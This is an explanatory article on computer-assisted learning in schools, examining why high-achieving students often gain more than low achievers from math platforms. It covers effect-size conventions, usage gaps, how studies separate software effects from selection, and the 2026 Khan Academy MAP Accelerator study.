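# Computer-assisted learning and unequal gains: why high-achieving students often learn more from it than low-achieving students

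## What is computer-assisted learning, and what does it mean to gain more from it?

Computer-assisted learning (CAL) is software that gives students lessons or practice problems with feedback, usually at each student's own pace. Schools use it mostly for mathematics and reading. The idea is older than the digital computer. In 1924 Sidney Pressey, a professor at Ohio State University, invented a machine that let students answer questions by pressing one of four keys. A later version dispensed candy for correct answers. Laurence Holt, who tells this history in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), sees the same basic design in today's widely used practice platforms, such as i-Ready, DreamBox, Khan Academy and IXL.

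Many modern programs are adaptive, meaning they choose each student's next problem based on that student's earlier answers. Adaptive programs include the older "intelligent tutoring systems", whose designers write the hints and explanations in advance. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), covers 11 such systems in American schools. All 11 gave feedback and put the questions in a sequence. Six showed worked examples, five let students ask for a hint, and only two had a sequence of videos. An AI tutor runs on a large language model and can hold a conversation with the student, which the older systems cannot. Emma Brunskill, a computer scientist, said in Stanford's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) that earlier math software mostly did without language and consisted of problem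 sets and maybe videos.

The case for computer-assisted learning (CAL) starts from how much students in the same class differ. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) write in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* that an average fifth-grade class has students working anywhere from a third-grade to an eighth-grade level. A single lesson will be too hard for some of them and too easy for others. Giving each student a human tutor would solve the problem but cost thousands of dollars per student per year. Software can give each student work at the right level, with immediate feedback, for far less.

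Most of these platforms rely on mastery learning, in which a student moves to a new skill only after showing command of the current one. The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom coined the term in 1968, according to Khan Academy. Platforms define command differently. On ASSISTments, a middle-school math platform, students practice a skill until they answer correctly three times in a row, according to *The impacts of learning analytics and A/B testing research*. On Khan Academy, a student who gets less than 70% of an exercise right has "attempted" the skill, one who gets 70 to 99% is "familiar" with it, and one who gets a perfect score is "proficient". To reach the top level, "mastered", a proficient student must get the skill right again on a later test that mixes several skills. A miss on such a test moves a proficient or mastered student down a level. Under rules like these, two students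 who spend the same hour on a program can pass very different numbers of skills. Some students practice a skill many times without ever passing it, which researchers call wheel-spinning.

### How researchers measure a gain

Studies report effects on test scores in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out students' scores are. Dividing a gain by the SD makes studies that used different tests roughly comparable. A student in the middle of the distribution who gains 0.10 SD overtakes about 4% of the others.

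An effect of 0.08 standard deviations (SD) is small by one convention and medium by another. Escueta, Quan and colleagues (2017), in *Education Technology*, give the rule of thumb among economists who study education: less than 0.10 SD is small, 0.10 to 0.25 is encouraging, 0.25 to 0.40 is large, and anything more is very large. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argued that the traditional benchmarks, which go back to Jacob Cohen, are misleading here because effects that Cohen would call small are large compared with what most real school programs achieve. According to the Shanker Institute's *Interpreting Effect Sizes In Education Research*, Kraft's benchmarks instead count anything under 0.05 SD as small, 0.05 to 0.20 as medium, and 0.20 or more as large. Kraft's *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (2023) supports these lower thresholds,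 reporting that 36% of the effects on standardized tests in randomized education trials were below 0.05 SD.

Effects this size make it hard to tell who gains more. If researchers split a trial's students into a stronger and a weaker half, the uncertainty around the difference in effect between the halves is roughly twice that around the overall effect. A trial just big enough to detect an average gain of 0.10 SD will usually miss a difference of 0.05 SD between strong and weak students, so "no significant difference" in such a trial is poor evidence that the gains were equal.

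Randomized trials give the most trustworthy estimates because a lottery decides who gets the program, so the two groups start out alike on average. Researchers usually report the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of offering the program and includes students who never used it. Suppose a quarter of the students use a program and gain 0.20 SD while the rest ignore it. The intent-to-treat effect is then 0.05 SD. Vendors often publish the gain among students who used the product as recommended. This number is larger but less reliable, because those students chose to be diligent. Hilary Yamtich, a fourth-grade teacher in Oakland who ran her own study, points out in Education Next that more motivated students are more likely to choose to use Khan Academy.

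### Three claims in one sentence

High achievers here are students with high prior achievement, meaning high test scores before the program began. The claim that they gain more from computer-assisted learning (CAL) could mean three things. First, they may practice more. Platform logs record dosage, the time each student actually spends practicing, and the difference in dosage between high and low achievers is the use gap. Second, they may get a higher return per hour, which is the test-score gain that one hour of practice causes. Third, the intent-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being offered the program, may be larger for them.

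A weak student might learn more per hour than a strong one and still gain less overall after practicing only a third as long. If a supervisor holds every student to the same timetable, the gap in practice time mostly disappears, and any remaining difference in gains has to come from how much each student learns per hour.

They also need different evidence. Researchers can see who practices from logs alone. To compare the effect of offering the software, they need to assign the offer by lottery and test students beforehand. The return per hour is the hardest to measure, because it depends on what the same student would have scored with an hour less, and researchers seldom assign hours at random. If they simply compare heavy and light users, the estimated effect of the software also includes the effect of whatever made the heavy users keen.

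If a program raises every student's score by 0.10 SD, the gap between strong and weak students stays the same. It narrows only if weak students gain more. But the same 0.10 SD may mean more to a student who usually learns slowly. Suppose a strong student normally advances 0.50 SD in a year and a weak one 0.20 SD. An extra 0.10 SD increases the strong student's yearly progress by 20% and the weak student's by 50%. A student can even gain more by one measure and less by the other. Gains of 0.12 SD for the strong student and 0.08 SD for the weak one widen the gap, yet they increase the strong student's progress by 24% and the weak student's by 40%. Both measures are correct, and researchers choose which to report. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) reports both for an adaptive program in Indian public schools. Students gained 0.22 SD in mathematics and 0.20 SD in Hindi over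 18 months, a 50 to 66% increase over the control group's productivity.

(All of this assumes that researchers divide both groups' gains by the same SD. Scores within a group of low achievers vary less than scores among all students, so a gain divided by the group's own spread will look bigger than it is.)

### Hours times return per hour

The claims about practice and about return fit together in a simple identity:

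gain = hours of practice × return per hour

The return is measured against what the student would otherwise have learned in that time, so an hour of software that replaces a good lesson can have a return of zero or less. The identity always holds if "return" means the average over all the hours a student practiced, but it is useful for prediction only if that average stays fairly steady as hours rise. Muralidharan and Singh's finding that learning gains were proportional to time on the platform gives some support for this. But Oreopoulos and colleagues cite an experiment by Bettinger and others in which 90 minutes a week helped about as much as 45, so the average return must have fallen by about half when the time doubled.

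The return per hour itself has two parts:

return per hour = skills mastered per hour × test gain per skill

*Coasting Through Class* (2026), a study of students who avoid practice during individual work in class, describes how class time leads to mastery. Allocated time makes practice possible, practice leads to completed problems, and successfully completed problems build up to mastery. Students can lose time at every step, and a student with a 30-minute slot may practice for only 15 minutes. Khan Academy estimates that every 10 new skills are associated with about one more point on New Jersey's state test. The estimate is based on year-to-year changes in use, and Khan Academy acknowledges that something else changing at the same time could explain part of it.

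In an invented example, high achievers practice for 10 hours in a year and gain 0.006 standard deviations (SD) per hour, or 0.060 SD in total. Low achievers practice for 4 hours and gain 0.003 SD per hour, or 0.012 SD in total. The program therefore widens the gap by 0.048 SD. The table shows what happens if the low achievers have the high achievers' hours, their gain per hour, or both.

| Low achievers get | Hours | Return per hour | Their gain | Gap left | Gap closed |
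|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.048 | – |
| Equal hours | 10 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.018 |
| Equal returns | 4 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.036 | 0.012 |
| Both | 10 | 0.006 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.048 |

Equalizing hours alone closes 0.018 of the 0.048 gap, and equalizing returns alone closes 0.012. The remaining 0.018 is the product of the two differences, six missing hours times 0.003 of missing return per hour, and it closes only if both are equalized. The share of the gap that comes from practice time therefore depends on which difference is equalized first. If hours are equalized first, they account for 0.018, a bit over a third of the gap. If returns are equalized first, each of the six hours is worth 0.006, so hours account for 0.036, or three quarters. Any single percentage reported for practice time reflects a choice of order, whether or not the study mentions it.

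Suppose each mastered skill is worth 0.003 SD to any student, and high achievers master two skills an hour while low achievers master one. High achievers then gain twice as much per hour, but both groups gain the same amount per skill. Something like this seems to occur in real data. Brunskill told Stanford that when she and her co-authors measured outcomes by skills mastered instead of time spent, students who started higher and lower benefited more equally, and she advises teachers to focus on progress over minutes. The advice is reasonable, but the finding is easy to overinterpret. Mastering a skill is already a form of learning, so dividing by skills mastered removes the difference in learning speed from the comparison, even though slower students still need more hours to master the same skills.

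### Where the expectation of unequal gains came from

The suspicion that help most benefits those who need it least is older than any of these platforms, and sociologists of science call this pattern the Matthew effect. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton used interviews with Nobel laureates to show that famous scientists get too much credit for joint work and simultaneous discoveries, and unknown ones too little. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "unto every one that hath shall be given".

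The phrase entered education through reading research. Stanovich (1986), in *Matthew effects in reading*, described a cycle in which a child who is slow to work out how letters map to sounds reads less than classmates do, and often has to read texts that are too hard. Without enough practice, the child continues to recognize words slowly, which takes up attention needed for understanding. Reading becomes unpleasant, so the child avoids it and falls further behind. Meanwhile, good readers gain vocabulary and general knowledge from reading, which makes the next book easier.

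Stanovich's evidence on practice came from Andrew Biemiller, who counted the words that first graders read in each reading session. In October, children in the most able groups read an average of 12.2 words each, and those in the least able groups read none. By January the averages were 51.9 and 11.5, and by April they were 81.4 and 31.6. Between January and April the difference grew from about 40 words to about 50, but the ratio fell from 4.5 to 2.6, so here too, whether the gap widened depends on how it is measured.

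In terms of the identity, Stanovich's point is that hours and returns reinforce each other. A low return this year may be the result of few hours last year, and splitting a single year's gap into hours and returns will not show this. However, the Matthew effect has not held up well as a general law of reading. Pfost, Hattie and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies of how early differences in reading develop and found inconsistent results, with no strong support for a general pattern of widening or narrowing gaps.

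Ceci and Papierno (2005), in *The rhetoric and reality of gap closing*, shifted the concern from the individual child to public policy. They argued that many kinds of intervention widen the gap between disadvantaged young people and their advantaged peers when offered to everyone rather than only to the disadvantaged. Disadvantaged young people may well gain, but their peers gain more. Ceci and Papierno did not treat this simply as a reason to drop such programs, since a country may also want to raise the achievement of its top students. They called for a national policy that openly addresses the trade-off.

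CAL often meets their condition, because a school district that licenses a platform usually gives it to strong and weak students alike. But there is also a good argument that CAL should help weak students most. Grade-level lessons are least suitable for students who are far behind, such as a fifth grader working at a third-grade level, so those students should gain the most from software that starts at their level. The evidence so far is mixed. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), which covers over 200,000 students in districts that licensed a Khan Academy program, found that higher achievers benefited most. Oreopoulos and colleagues found gains across achievement levels in a trial in India that put staff in schools to protect the weekly practice time.

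## Who uses learning software, and how much?

Most students whose schools provide a learning platform use it very little, and many never open it. Khan Academy's *Elevating Math Scores* (2023) reports how much 329,957 students in grades 3 to 8 used MAP Accelerator, a program that builds a practice plan from each student's score on the MAP Growth test. In the 2021–22 school year, 41% did not use the program at all, another 43% averaged less than 15 minutes a week, and only 5.5% reached the recommended 30 minutes.

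Laurence Holt called this the "5 percent problem" in Education Next. He listed studies of four popular math platforms that reported gains of 0.14 to 0.26 SD among students who used the program as recommended. In the study with the largest gain, an earlier study of MAP Accelerator, 4.7% of students did so. Holt compared this to a drug that 95 of 100 patients did not take as prescribed. He also suggested that the few diligent students might have gained just as much from practicing with pencil and paper.

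### How many students reach the recommended level

Holt writes that the share is similarly low for other programs, but the figures vary more than this suggests. The table's Zearn figures come from *Efficacy Analysis of Zearn Math in DC Public Schools* (Szatrowski, Rickel and Rosemond, 2022), a report by the nonprofit that makes Zearn. The i-Ready figures are the company's own, published in *The Practice Problem* (Korbey, 2025). Only averages are available for DreamBox and for ST Math, a program of visual puzzles. Those for DreamBox come from Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research (2016), and those for ST Math come from *Exploring ST Math's Implementation and Impact* (2020), a report by Proving Ground, a project of the same center.

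| Program | Recommended use | Students who reached it |
|---|---|---|
| MAP Accelerator, 2020–21 | 30 minutes a week | 4.7% |
| MAP Accelerator, 2021–22 | 30 minutes a week | 5.5% |
| Zearn, Washington, DC, 2021–22 | 3 lessons a week | about 2% |
| i-Ready math | 30–49 minutes a week for 18 weeks | about 60% in early grades, 40% in middle school |
| DreamBox, two school systems | 60–90 minutes a week | unknown; the average was 35–44 minutes in weeks with any use |
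| ST Math, 12 school systems | 90 minutes a week | unknown; the average was 49 minutes |

(The Zearn share is 379 heavy users out of 21,621 students in grades 1 to 6. It is a little too low, because the 379 include only students with test scores.)

i-Ready is the exception, partly because its bar is lower. A student can clear it with 30 minutes a week in half the weeks of a 36-week school year, which is nine hours. Thirty minutes in every week would take 18. But students do seem to spend more time on i-Ready than on most platforms. Auletto (2024), in *How Students Use Digital Learning Materials*, found that the median user spent 22 hours on it in 2021–22, counting reading and math together. The lightest tenth spent four hours or less.

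### What the reported gains measure

The 0.26 SD for MAP Accelerator is not directly comparable with the effects most trials report. Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Millwood Hill, in *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*, measured each student's growth from fall to spring and divided it by the SD of growth among students with the same starting score. Most trials divide by the SD of the scores themselves, which is larger. In the Harvard data on DreamBox, which include the same test, the SD of growth was 40% to 64% of the SD of scores. At that ratio, 0.26 SD of growth is roughly 0.10 to 0.17 SD of scores, which is a respectable gain but not a large one by Kraft's benchmarks.

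Holt's figure of 0.20 SD for DreamBox seems to describe an amount of use that few students reached. Harvard researchers studied nearly 3,000 students a year in Howard County, Maryland, and in the Rocketship charter schools in California. Each hour of lessons was associated with a gain on the MAP test of 0.005 SD in Howard County and 0.012 SD at Rocketship, and students averaged seven or eight hours of lessons in 2014–15. Discovery Education's *Harvard Study Suggests DreamBox Math Impact on Student Learning Outcomes*, a vendor's page, extrapolates from these results to 60 minutes a week and reports a gain of 7.5 points. If these are percentile points, they equal about 0.19 SD for a student in the middle of the distribution, close to Holt's figure.

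Whole classes gained much less. Harvard researchers matched students in DreamBox classrooms with similar students in Howard County schools without the program. The DreamBox students, including those who barely used it, scored 0.04 to 0.05 standard deviations higher on average.

The evidence on i-Ready and IXL is also weaker than it looks from the headline figures. HumRRO, a nonprofit research organization, found no statistically significant effect of i-Ready's math lessons after one or two years. It did find an effect of 0.24 SD for students who used the program consistently in all three years from grade 3 to grade 5, but students and schools that keep up steady use for three years are an unusual group. Evidence for ESSA, a public database of program ratings, lists one study of IXL Math, with 545 students and an average effect of 0.08 SD, a little over half of the 0.14 SD that Holt quotes.

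### Why comparing heavy and light users can mislead

Simply comparing heavy and light users does not separate the software's effect from the effect of whatever made the heavy users keen. The two groups' teachers may differ too, since teachers who push the software might also be better at developing skills in other ways (Doran, 2016, *Harvard Researchers Probe Student Time Spent Using DreamBox Math Software*).

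Adjusting for prior achievement only partly solves this problem. It ensures that the students compared started the year at the same level, but not that they would have learned at the same speed. A student who has just begun to take math seriously will spend more time on the software and also learn more from everything else.

Faster learning can also lead to higher recorded use. Zearn counts lessons completed, and its lessons include a short assessment, so students who learn quickly tend to finish more of them in the same time. Sorting students by lessons completed therefore puts fast learners in the heavy-use group even if everyone practiced for equally long.

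Grimaldi and colleagues looked for such hidden differences by checking students' growth in reading, which MAP Accelerator, a math program, does not teach. Students who spent more time on the program also grew more in reading, which suggests that they differed from light users in other ways. The researchers therefore subtracted the gap in reading growth between heavy and light users from the gap in math growth, and the 0.26 is what remained. This removes influences that help both subjects equally, such as supportive parents, but not influences specific to math, such as a good math teacher, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

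Another way is to follow the same students over time. Khan Academy did this with 102,446 students who took the tests in two consecutive years. Each extra hour on the program was associated with an extra 0.018 SD of growth, so 18 more hours would predict 0.33 SD. But fewer than 1% of students increased their use by that much, and the average increase of 1.1 hours predicts 0.02 SD. This method controls for traits that stay constant, such as steady diligence, but a student who becomes more enthusiastic could still both practice more and score higher.

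Proving Ground used a similar design for ST Math and got a clearer result. Students who raised their weekly use by more than 10 minutes between fall and spring gained about 0.04 SD more on state math tests than similar students whose use stayed flat. They gained no more in English, so general motivation is a less likely explanation. The extra math gain was 0.063 SD for students who started at 10 minutes a week or less, but under 0.02 SD and statistically indistinguishable from zero for those who started above 25 minutes. If this holds elsewhere, students who now practice least would gain the most from extra minutes.

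In Howard County, the district rather than the students chose which schools got DreamBox, which allows a rare direct check on comparisons of heavy and light users. On the state test, the relationship between hours and scores predicted a gain of 0.114 SD at average use, while the comparison with schools that lacked the program gave 0.042 SD, just over a third as much. On the MAP test the two methods roughly agreed, with 0.036 SD from hours and 0.048 SD from the school comparison. Comparing users by their hours can therefore exaggerate the gain, though it does not always, and a reader of a vendor's report has no way to tell when it does.

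This design is still common. For example, WestEd's *The Impact of Zearn Math in Virginia* (2026) compares students who completed three or more lessons a week with similar students who used the platform little or not at all.

### Who the heavy users are

In Washington, DC, Zearn's heaviest users came disproportionately from better-off families. Szatrowski and colleagues defined heavy use as three or more lessons a week, or about 90 a year. Of the heavy users they analyzed, 16% were "at-risk", compared with 45% of students in the district. The at-risk category includes students who are homeless, in foster care or in families that qualify for welfare or food assistance. Black or Latino students made up 47% of heavy users and 78% of the district. Use was highest in the city's wealthiest wards and highest-achieving schools.

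In the same report, however, heavy users who started two or more grades behind gained 18 points more on the i-Ready test than matched light users, while those who started at or above grade level gained 5 points more. Zearn concludes that its program helps struggling students most. But only 83 of the 990 matched heavy users started that far behind. A student two grades behind who completes 90 lessons is unusual, and probably has an unusually determined teacher or parent. Szatrowski and colleagues chose not to estimate the intent-to-treat effect. They write that that estimate is best for measuring impact in real conditions, but that they wanted to learn what full use could achieve and to encourage more of it.

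In the 2022 study of MAP Accelerator, which covered 181,000 students, heavy use did not tilt toward the well-off in this way. Of the students who reached 30 minutes a week, 56% attended high-poverty schools, compared with 52% of the whole sample. Hispanic students were 43% of these heavy users and 35% of the sample. The estimated benefits were also similar across gender, ethnicity and school poverty, but they were much smaller in districts where at least 20% of students were still learning English. These districts had 24% of the heavy users but only 7% of the sample. Their students moved up a level in 5.3 skills per hour, compared with 8.9 in districts with few English learners, a difference that would not be visible from minutes of use alone.

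Neither study settles whether high achievers practice more, because family income and ethnicity are correlated with prior achievement but don't measure it. Ethnic groups in a district could use the software equally while the strongest students in each group did most of the practice. Use could also differ sharply between rich and poor schools while strong and weak students within each school practiced equally.

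The most direct evidence on how use varies with prior achievement comes from the i-Ready program. Auletto analyzed over 300 million lessons by 4.3 million elementary students and found that those who began the year on grade level completed more lessons, spent more time on the platform, and were slightly more likely to pass than those who began below it. Both groups spent the same amount of time per lesson. The data come from 2021–22, when the pandemic was still disrupting schools, and cover only students who used the program, so they miss any difference between the groups in how many students never started.

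*The Uncertain Role of Educational Software in Remediating Student Learning* (Baloch, Kane and colleagues, 2022) also reports that students with lower prior achievement used a math program less each week in the school systems studied. Local leaders suspected that the grade-level problems were too hard for these students, so the vendor gave the lowest-scoring quarter a version that began with material from earlier grades. A comparison of students just below and just above the cutoff found that the easier version sped up progress by about 22% but did not raise test scores. Most students never reached the grade-level material.

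Struggling students don't always lose out by using the software less. Korbey reports that students who are furthest behind often miss time on the platform because a teacher has pulled them out for small-group or individual help. If that help is better than the software, the gap in use overstates how much they miss.

In some places, lower-achieving students use the software more. In Howard County, students with lower scores the year before spent more time on DreamBox because teachers used it to help them catch up. The correlation between prior score and time was weak, at −0.13 in one year and −0.18 in the next, so prior scores explained at most about 3% of the variation in time. At Rocketship, prior achievement made almost no difference to time spent.

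### Do students decide, or schools?

The difference between Howard County and Washington suggests that adults strongly influence which students practice. Researchers can test this by comparing how much practice time varies between classrooms or schools with how much it varies among students in the same class. If students alone decided how much to practice, and schools had similar students, most of the variation would be within classes.

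Much of the variation in how much students use learning software is between schools and teachers. In Howard County in 2013–14, 34% of the variation in DreamBox use was between schools and another 23% was between teachers in the same school. At Rocketship, schools and teachers together accounted for 74% of the variation that year and 63% the next. For MAP Accelerator, teachers, schools and districts accounted for 57%. Proving Ground also found that ST Math use varied much more by teacher and school than among students in the same class. Among Howard County teachers who used DreamBox in two consecutive years, the correlation between average use in the first year and the second was 0.78.

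This weakens the simplest account of selection, in which keen students log on and others don't. Selection is still a problem, because a teacher who sets aside time for practice every week may be more organized in general. Some of the variation between schools may also reflect differences between their students, so 57% is not a pure measure of adult decisions. Between a quarter and two-fifths of the variation is within classes, where some students practice far more than others under the same teacher.

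If high-achieving schools schedule more time on the platform, as they did in Washington, their students will practice more even when all students in the city are equally willing to.

### When use is voluntary

When help is optional, people who are already doing well tend to use more of it. Free online university courses were an early example, and price was not the obstacle, since anyone with an internet connection could enroll. Hansen and Reich (2015), in *Democratizing Education?*, studied 68 courses that Harvard and MIT offered between 2012 and 2014. American participants tended to live in richer and better-educated neighborhoods than the average American, and registrants with more socioeconomic resources were more likely to earn a certificate. The gaps were larger for teenagers and young adults.

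Students with low grades were also less likely to use optional online tutoring. Robinson, Bisht and Loeb (2025), in *The Inequity of Opt-in Educational Resources*, studied a school system that gave students free, on-demand access to online tutors. The tutors were people, so this was not computer-assisted learning, but students also had to log on without being told to. Only 19% ever did. Among students who had received a D or an F in the fall of 2020, 12% did, according to The Hechinger Report's *Many schools are buying on-demand tutoring*. Students who were doing well were twice as likely to use the service as those at risk of failing.

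The researchers then ran a randomized trial with 4,763 students to see whether messages would increase use of the service. Messages to students alone made no difference. Messages to both parents and students raised use by 46%, but more than 70% of students still never tried the service.

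## Do high achievers gain more in ordinary classrooms?

High achievers gained the most in the largest study of learning software in ordinary classrooms, although the average gain was small. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world*, by Taryn Eames, Emma Brunskill, Bogdan Yamkovenko, Kodi Weatherholtz and Philip Oreopoulos (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, January 2026), uses three years of records from American districts that licensed MAP Accelerator, a Khan Academy program. In 2021–22, 41% of students never opened it. The data include 490,000 observations of 214,000 students, with 11,000 teachers in 1,000 schools, according to the educational technology newsletter On EdTech (*Interesting reads this week*, 2026).

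Earlier experiments often relied on volunteers, extra training and high targets for practice. Eames and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a district buys the program and teachers use it as they see fit. Practice time was not randomly assigned, so they needed another way to separate the software's effect from other differences between heavy and light users.

### How the method works

Heavy and light users can differ in their motivation and their teachers. Yamkovenko points out in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that both can also change from year to year, for instance when a student gets a tutor or a teacher takes a training course.

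Like Khan Academy's earlier year-to-year analysis, the statistical model accounts for steady differences between students by comparing each student with the same student in other years. Researchers call each student's baseline a student fixed effect.

Changes in a student's life are harder to account for. Suppose a girl gets a tutor, starts to enjoy math, and goes from 5 hours a year on Khan Academy to 25 while her classmates stay at 5. Her score rises mostly because of the tutor, but if we compared her two years, we would attribute the gain to the software. Eames and colleagues therefore use the average hours of a student's classmates (the other 29 in a class of 30) instead of the student's own hours. The girl's figure stays at 5 in both years, so her gain isn't attributed to the software.

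The model also gives each teacher a baseline, which removes lasting differences in teaching, so it compares the same teacher's classes in different years. If a teacher's class averages 4 hours one year and 10 the next, the model checks whether students in the second class did better than expected, given their own results in other years and the teacher's usual results.

A remaining concern is that teachers may change in other ways in the same year that they raise their use of Khan Academy. Yamkovenko argues that teachers mostly change their use for reasons that don't raise scores by themselves, such as a new school policy, training in the tool, or a change of mind about the product. He reports three checks. Teachers in the same school tended to change their use together, so school policy probably mattered more than individual effort. Changes in math practice were unrelated to reading scores,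 which a general improvement in teaching should have raised. When the researchers replaced the classroom average with the school average, the results were essentially the same.

These checks are useful but not conclusive. If schools drive the changes, improvement by individual teachers is a smaller concern than what else a school does when it decides to push math. A principal might adopt a new textbook, hire tutors and schedule more time on Khan Academy in the same year, and the school-level version would attribute the combined effect to the software. Reading scores would not reveal this, because the other measures would also be specific to math. The reading check is also weaker in middle school, where math and reading usually have different teachers. So the estimated effect may be somewhat too high.

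This study isn't a randomized trial, and Brunskill said that confounding factors could remain. But she also told Stanford that although randomized trials can be very powerful evidence of cause and effect, their settings may be hard to reproduce at scale because administrators are keen and researchers provide extra support. Khan Academy classifies the study as "moderate" evidence, one step below its randomized trials, using the federal education law's grades for research on school programs.

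### The size of the average gain

A class that practices for 6.6 hours a year, about 11 minutes a week, gains 0.031 SD in math compared with a class that doesn't practice. Eames and colleagues project a gain of 0.085 SD at the recommended 30 minutes a week, or 18 hours over a 36-week school year. Both figures work out to about 0.0047 SD per hour, which Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, also report as the study's average.

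The gain at typical use would move a median student past about 1% of other students, and the gain at recommended use would move them past about 3%. By Kraft's benchmarks, the first gain is small and the second is medium.

The estimate is lower than Khan Academy's earlier one of 0.018 SD of growth per hour, which was based on changes in students' own hours. If the SD of growth is 40% to 64% of the SD of scores, as in the Harvard data on DreamBox, the earlier estimate equals 0.007 to 0.012 SD of scores per hour. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that the newer method lowered the estimate by a third or more. Part of the difference is probably bias that using the classmates' average removes.

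Gains rose in a roughly straight line with practice. Brunskill told Stanford that this surprised her, since she had expected students to need some minimum amount of practice before they benefited at all. This is good news for low achievers, because many of them would never have reached a minimum of, say, ten hours.

The line covers only about 0 to 30 hours a year. It is consistent with the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 90 minutes a week helped about as much as 45. Over a 36-week year, those doses come to 54 and 27 hours, so one is near the top of the line's range and the other is far beyond it. The return per hour may well stay steady up to about 30 hours and fall after that, so multiplying 0.0047 by 100 hours would not give a reliable estimate.

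Oreopoulos and Low ran a randomized trial that gives a rough check on the average. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, they randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy in the remedial math sessions that students behind grade level already attended. The software included an AI tutor, which students seldom used. The gain was 0.0072 SD per hour, with a standard error of 0.0040, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.015, and 0.0047 is well within this wide range. The comparison was fairly demanding because the control grades spent the same sessions on other remedial math, some of it with other software.

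### Where strong and weak students differ

Higher-achieving students benefited most. Eames and colleagues say this is because these students spend more time on the program and progress through more skills. Oreopoulos and Low, citing the same study, add that weaker students also appear to gain less per hour.

Measuring practice by the class average complicates the comparison between strong and weak students. Suppose a teacher raises average practice by one hour, with strong students practicing 75 minutes more and weak students 45 minutes more. If everyone learns 0.0047 SD per hour of their own practice, the strong students gain 0.0059 SD and the weak ones 0.0035 SD. The strong students seem to learn 67% faster per hour of class-average practice, although both groups learn the same amount per hour of their own practice. Whenever strong students practice more than their classmates, gains per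 class hour reflect both how much each group practices and how much it learns per hour.

The gap gets smaller when the researchers count mastered skills instead of time, as Brunskill noted in saying that students benefit "more equally." A mastered skill seems to be worth nearly as much on the test for a low achiever as for a high achiever. If so, most of the gap must arise earlier, in how much students practice and how quickly practice leads to mastery. This fits with *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, in which Norberg and Fancsali found, using data on over 15,000 students, that learning rates in math software differ surprisingly little.

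The result per skill is less solid than the result per hour, for two reasons. First, a teacher can schedule an hour of Khan Academy but not a number of mastered skills, because mastery depends partly on what students learn elsewhere. A class with a better textbook will pass more skills on the platform and also score higher on the test, even if the software teaches nothing. Second, the skills differ between students. A strong fifth grader may be mastering sixth-grade skills while a weak one masters third-grade skills, and a strong student may pass some skills quickly because they were already familiar. The roughly equal gains per skill therefore average over quite different kinds of work.

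Gains also differed between classrooms. In the classes that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently, students gained 0.0086 SD per hour, nearly twice the average. At that rate, 30 minutes a week would add about 0.155 SD a year instead of 0.085. Eames and colleagues suggest that teachers could reduce achievement gaps by encouraging students, especially struggling ones, to use their time to master skills. This assumes that teachers control the difference, and some surely do, for instance by making sure students attempt problems and don't just watch videos. But a class full of high achievers will also master skills quickly, so prior achievement could again explain part of the higher gain.

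The unequal gains can't have widened the achievement gap by much at these levels of use. In the worst case short of harm, the weaker half of students would gain nothing and the stronger half would gain twice the average, or 0.062 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the two halves already differ by about 1.6 SD, so a year of such practice would widen the gap by about 4%. At the recommended 30 minutes a week, the same worst case would widen it by about 11%.

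### What a skill is worth

In *What Is the Impact of Learning a Skill on Khan Academy?*, Yamkovenko and Weatherholtz describe an earlier study by Khan Academy researchers, presented in 2024, that followed the same students over three years. It measured growth on the MAP test as a percentage of the target for each student's grade. A typical fifth grader should gain about 10 points from fall to spring, so a student who gains 8 has reached 80% of the target. Each additional skill a student mastered, compared with the year before, raised this percentage by about half a percentage point. A student who went from 10 skills in fifth grade to 40 in sixth could therefore expect to move from 80% of the target to about 95%.

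Half a percentage point of a 10-point target is 0.05 points on the test. In the Tennessee trial, one SD on the same test was 15 to 19 points, depending on which students the researchers counted. Each skill therefore corresponds to about 0.003 SD, and the 30 extra skills in the example to about 0.09 SD.

The 2026 study points to the same value. Grimaldi, in *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains*, gives its result as 0.09 to 0.18 SD for 30 more minutes a week or 60 more skills a year. The lower figure matches the projection for 30 minutes, and 0.18 SD for 60 skills is 0.003 SD per skill. The two targets are different amounts of work, so these figures don't show that aiming for skills doubles the benefit of the same practice. Thirty minutes a week adds up to about 18 hours over a school year, and a student would have to master more than three skills an hour to reach 60 in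 that time. A struggling student may need far longer.

Yamkovenko and Weatherholtz report that the gain per skill appeared across different demographic groups. We can infer little from this about high and low achievers, since every demographic group contains both.

### Khan Academy's role in the research

Yamkovenko and Weatherholtz work for Khan Academy, and Brunskill serves on its Research Advisory Board, which Stanford added to its story after publication. The code is public in the *Replication Package for "Computer-Assisted Learning in the Real World"* (2025), but the data belong to Khan Academy and to NWEA, which makes the MAP test, and they won't release them publicly. Other researchers can check the calculations in the code, but they must ask Yamkovenko about access to the data to run them.

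Yamkovenko replies that the journal has extremely rigorous peer review, accepts only 13% of submissions, and published the study for its careful methods and impartial analysis. This is only partly reassuring, because peer reviewers can judge a design but rarely rebuild a data set. The results are also somewhat reassuring, since a company looking for good publicity would be unlikely to report a gain of 0.031 SD at typical use, or that its weakest students benefit least.

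### The opposite result in Newark

Khan Academy's *Newark Study White Paper* found that the weakest students gained the most per hour of use. It covers 13 schools in Newark, New Jersey, with over 6,000 students in grades 3 to 8, most of them from low-income families. These students used the program much more than students in the national data. They averaged 20 hours in 2022–23 and 26 in 2023–24, and over 70% reached 30 minutes a week in the second year, compared with 5.5% of MAP Accelerator students two years earlier.

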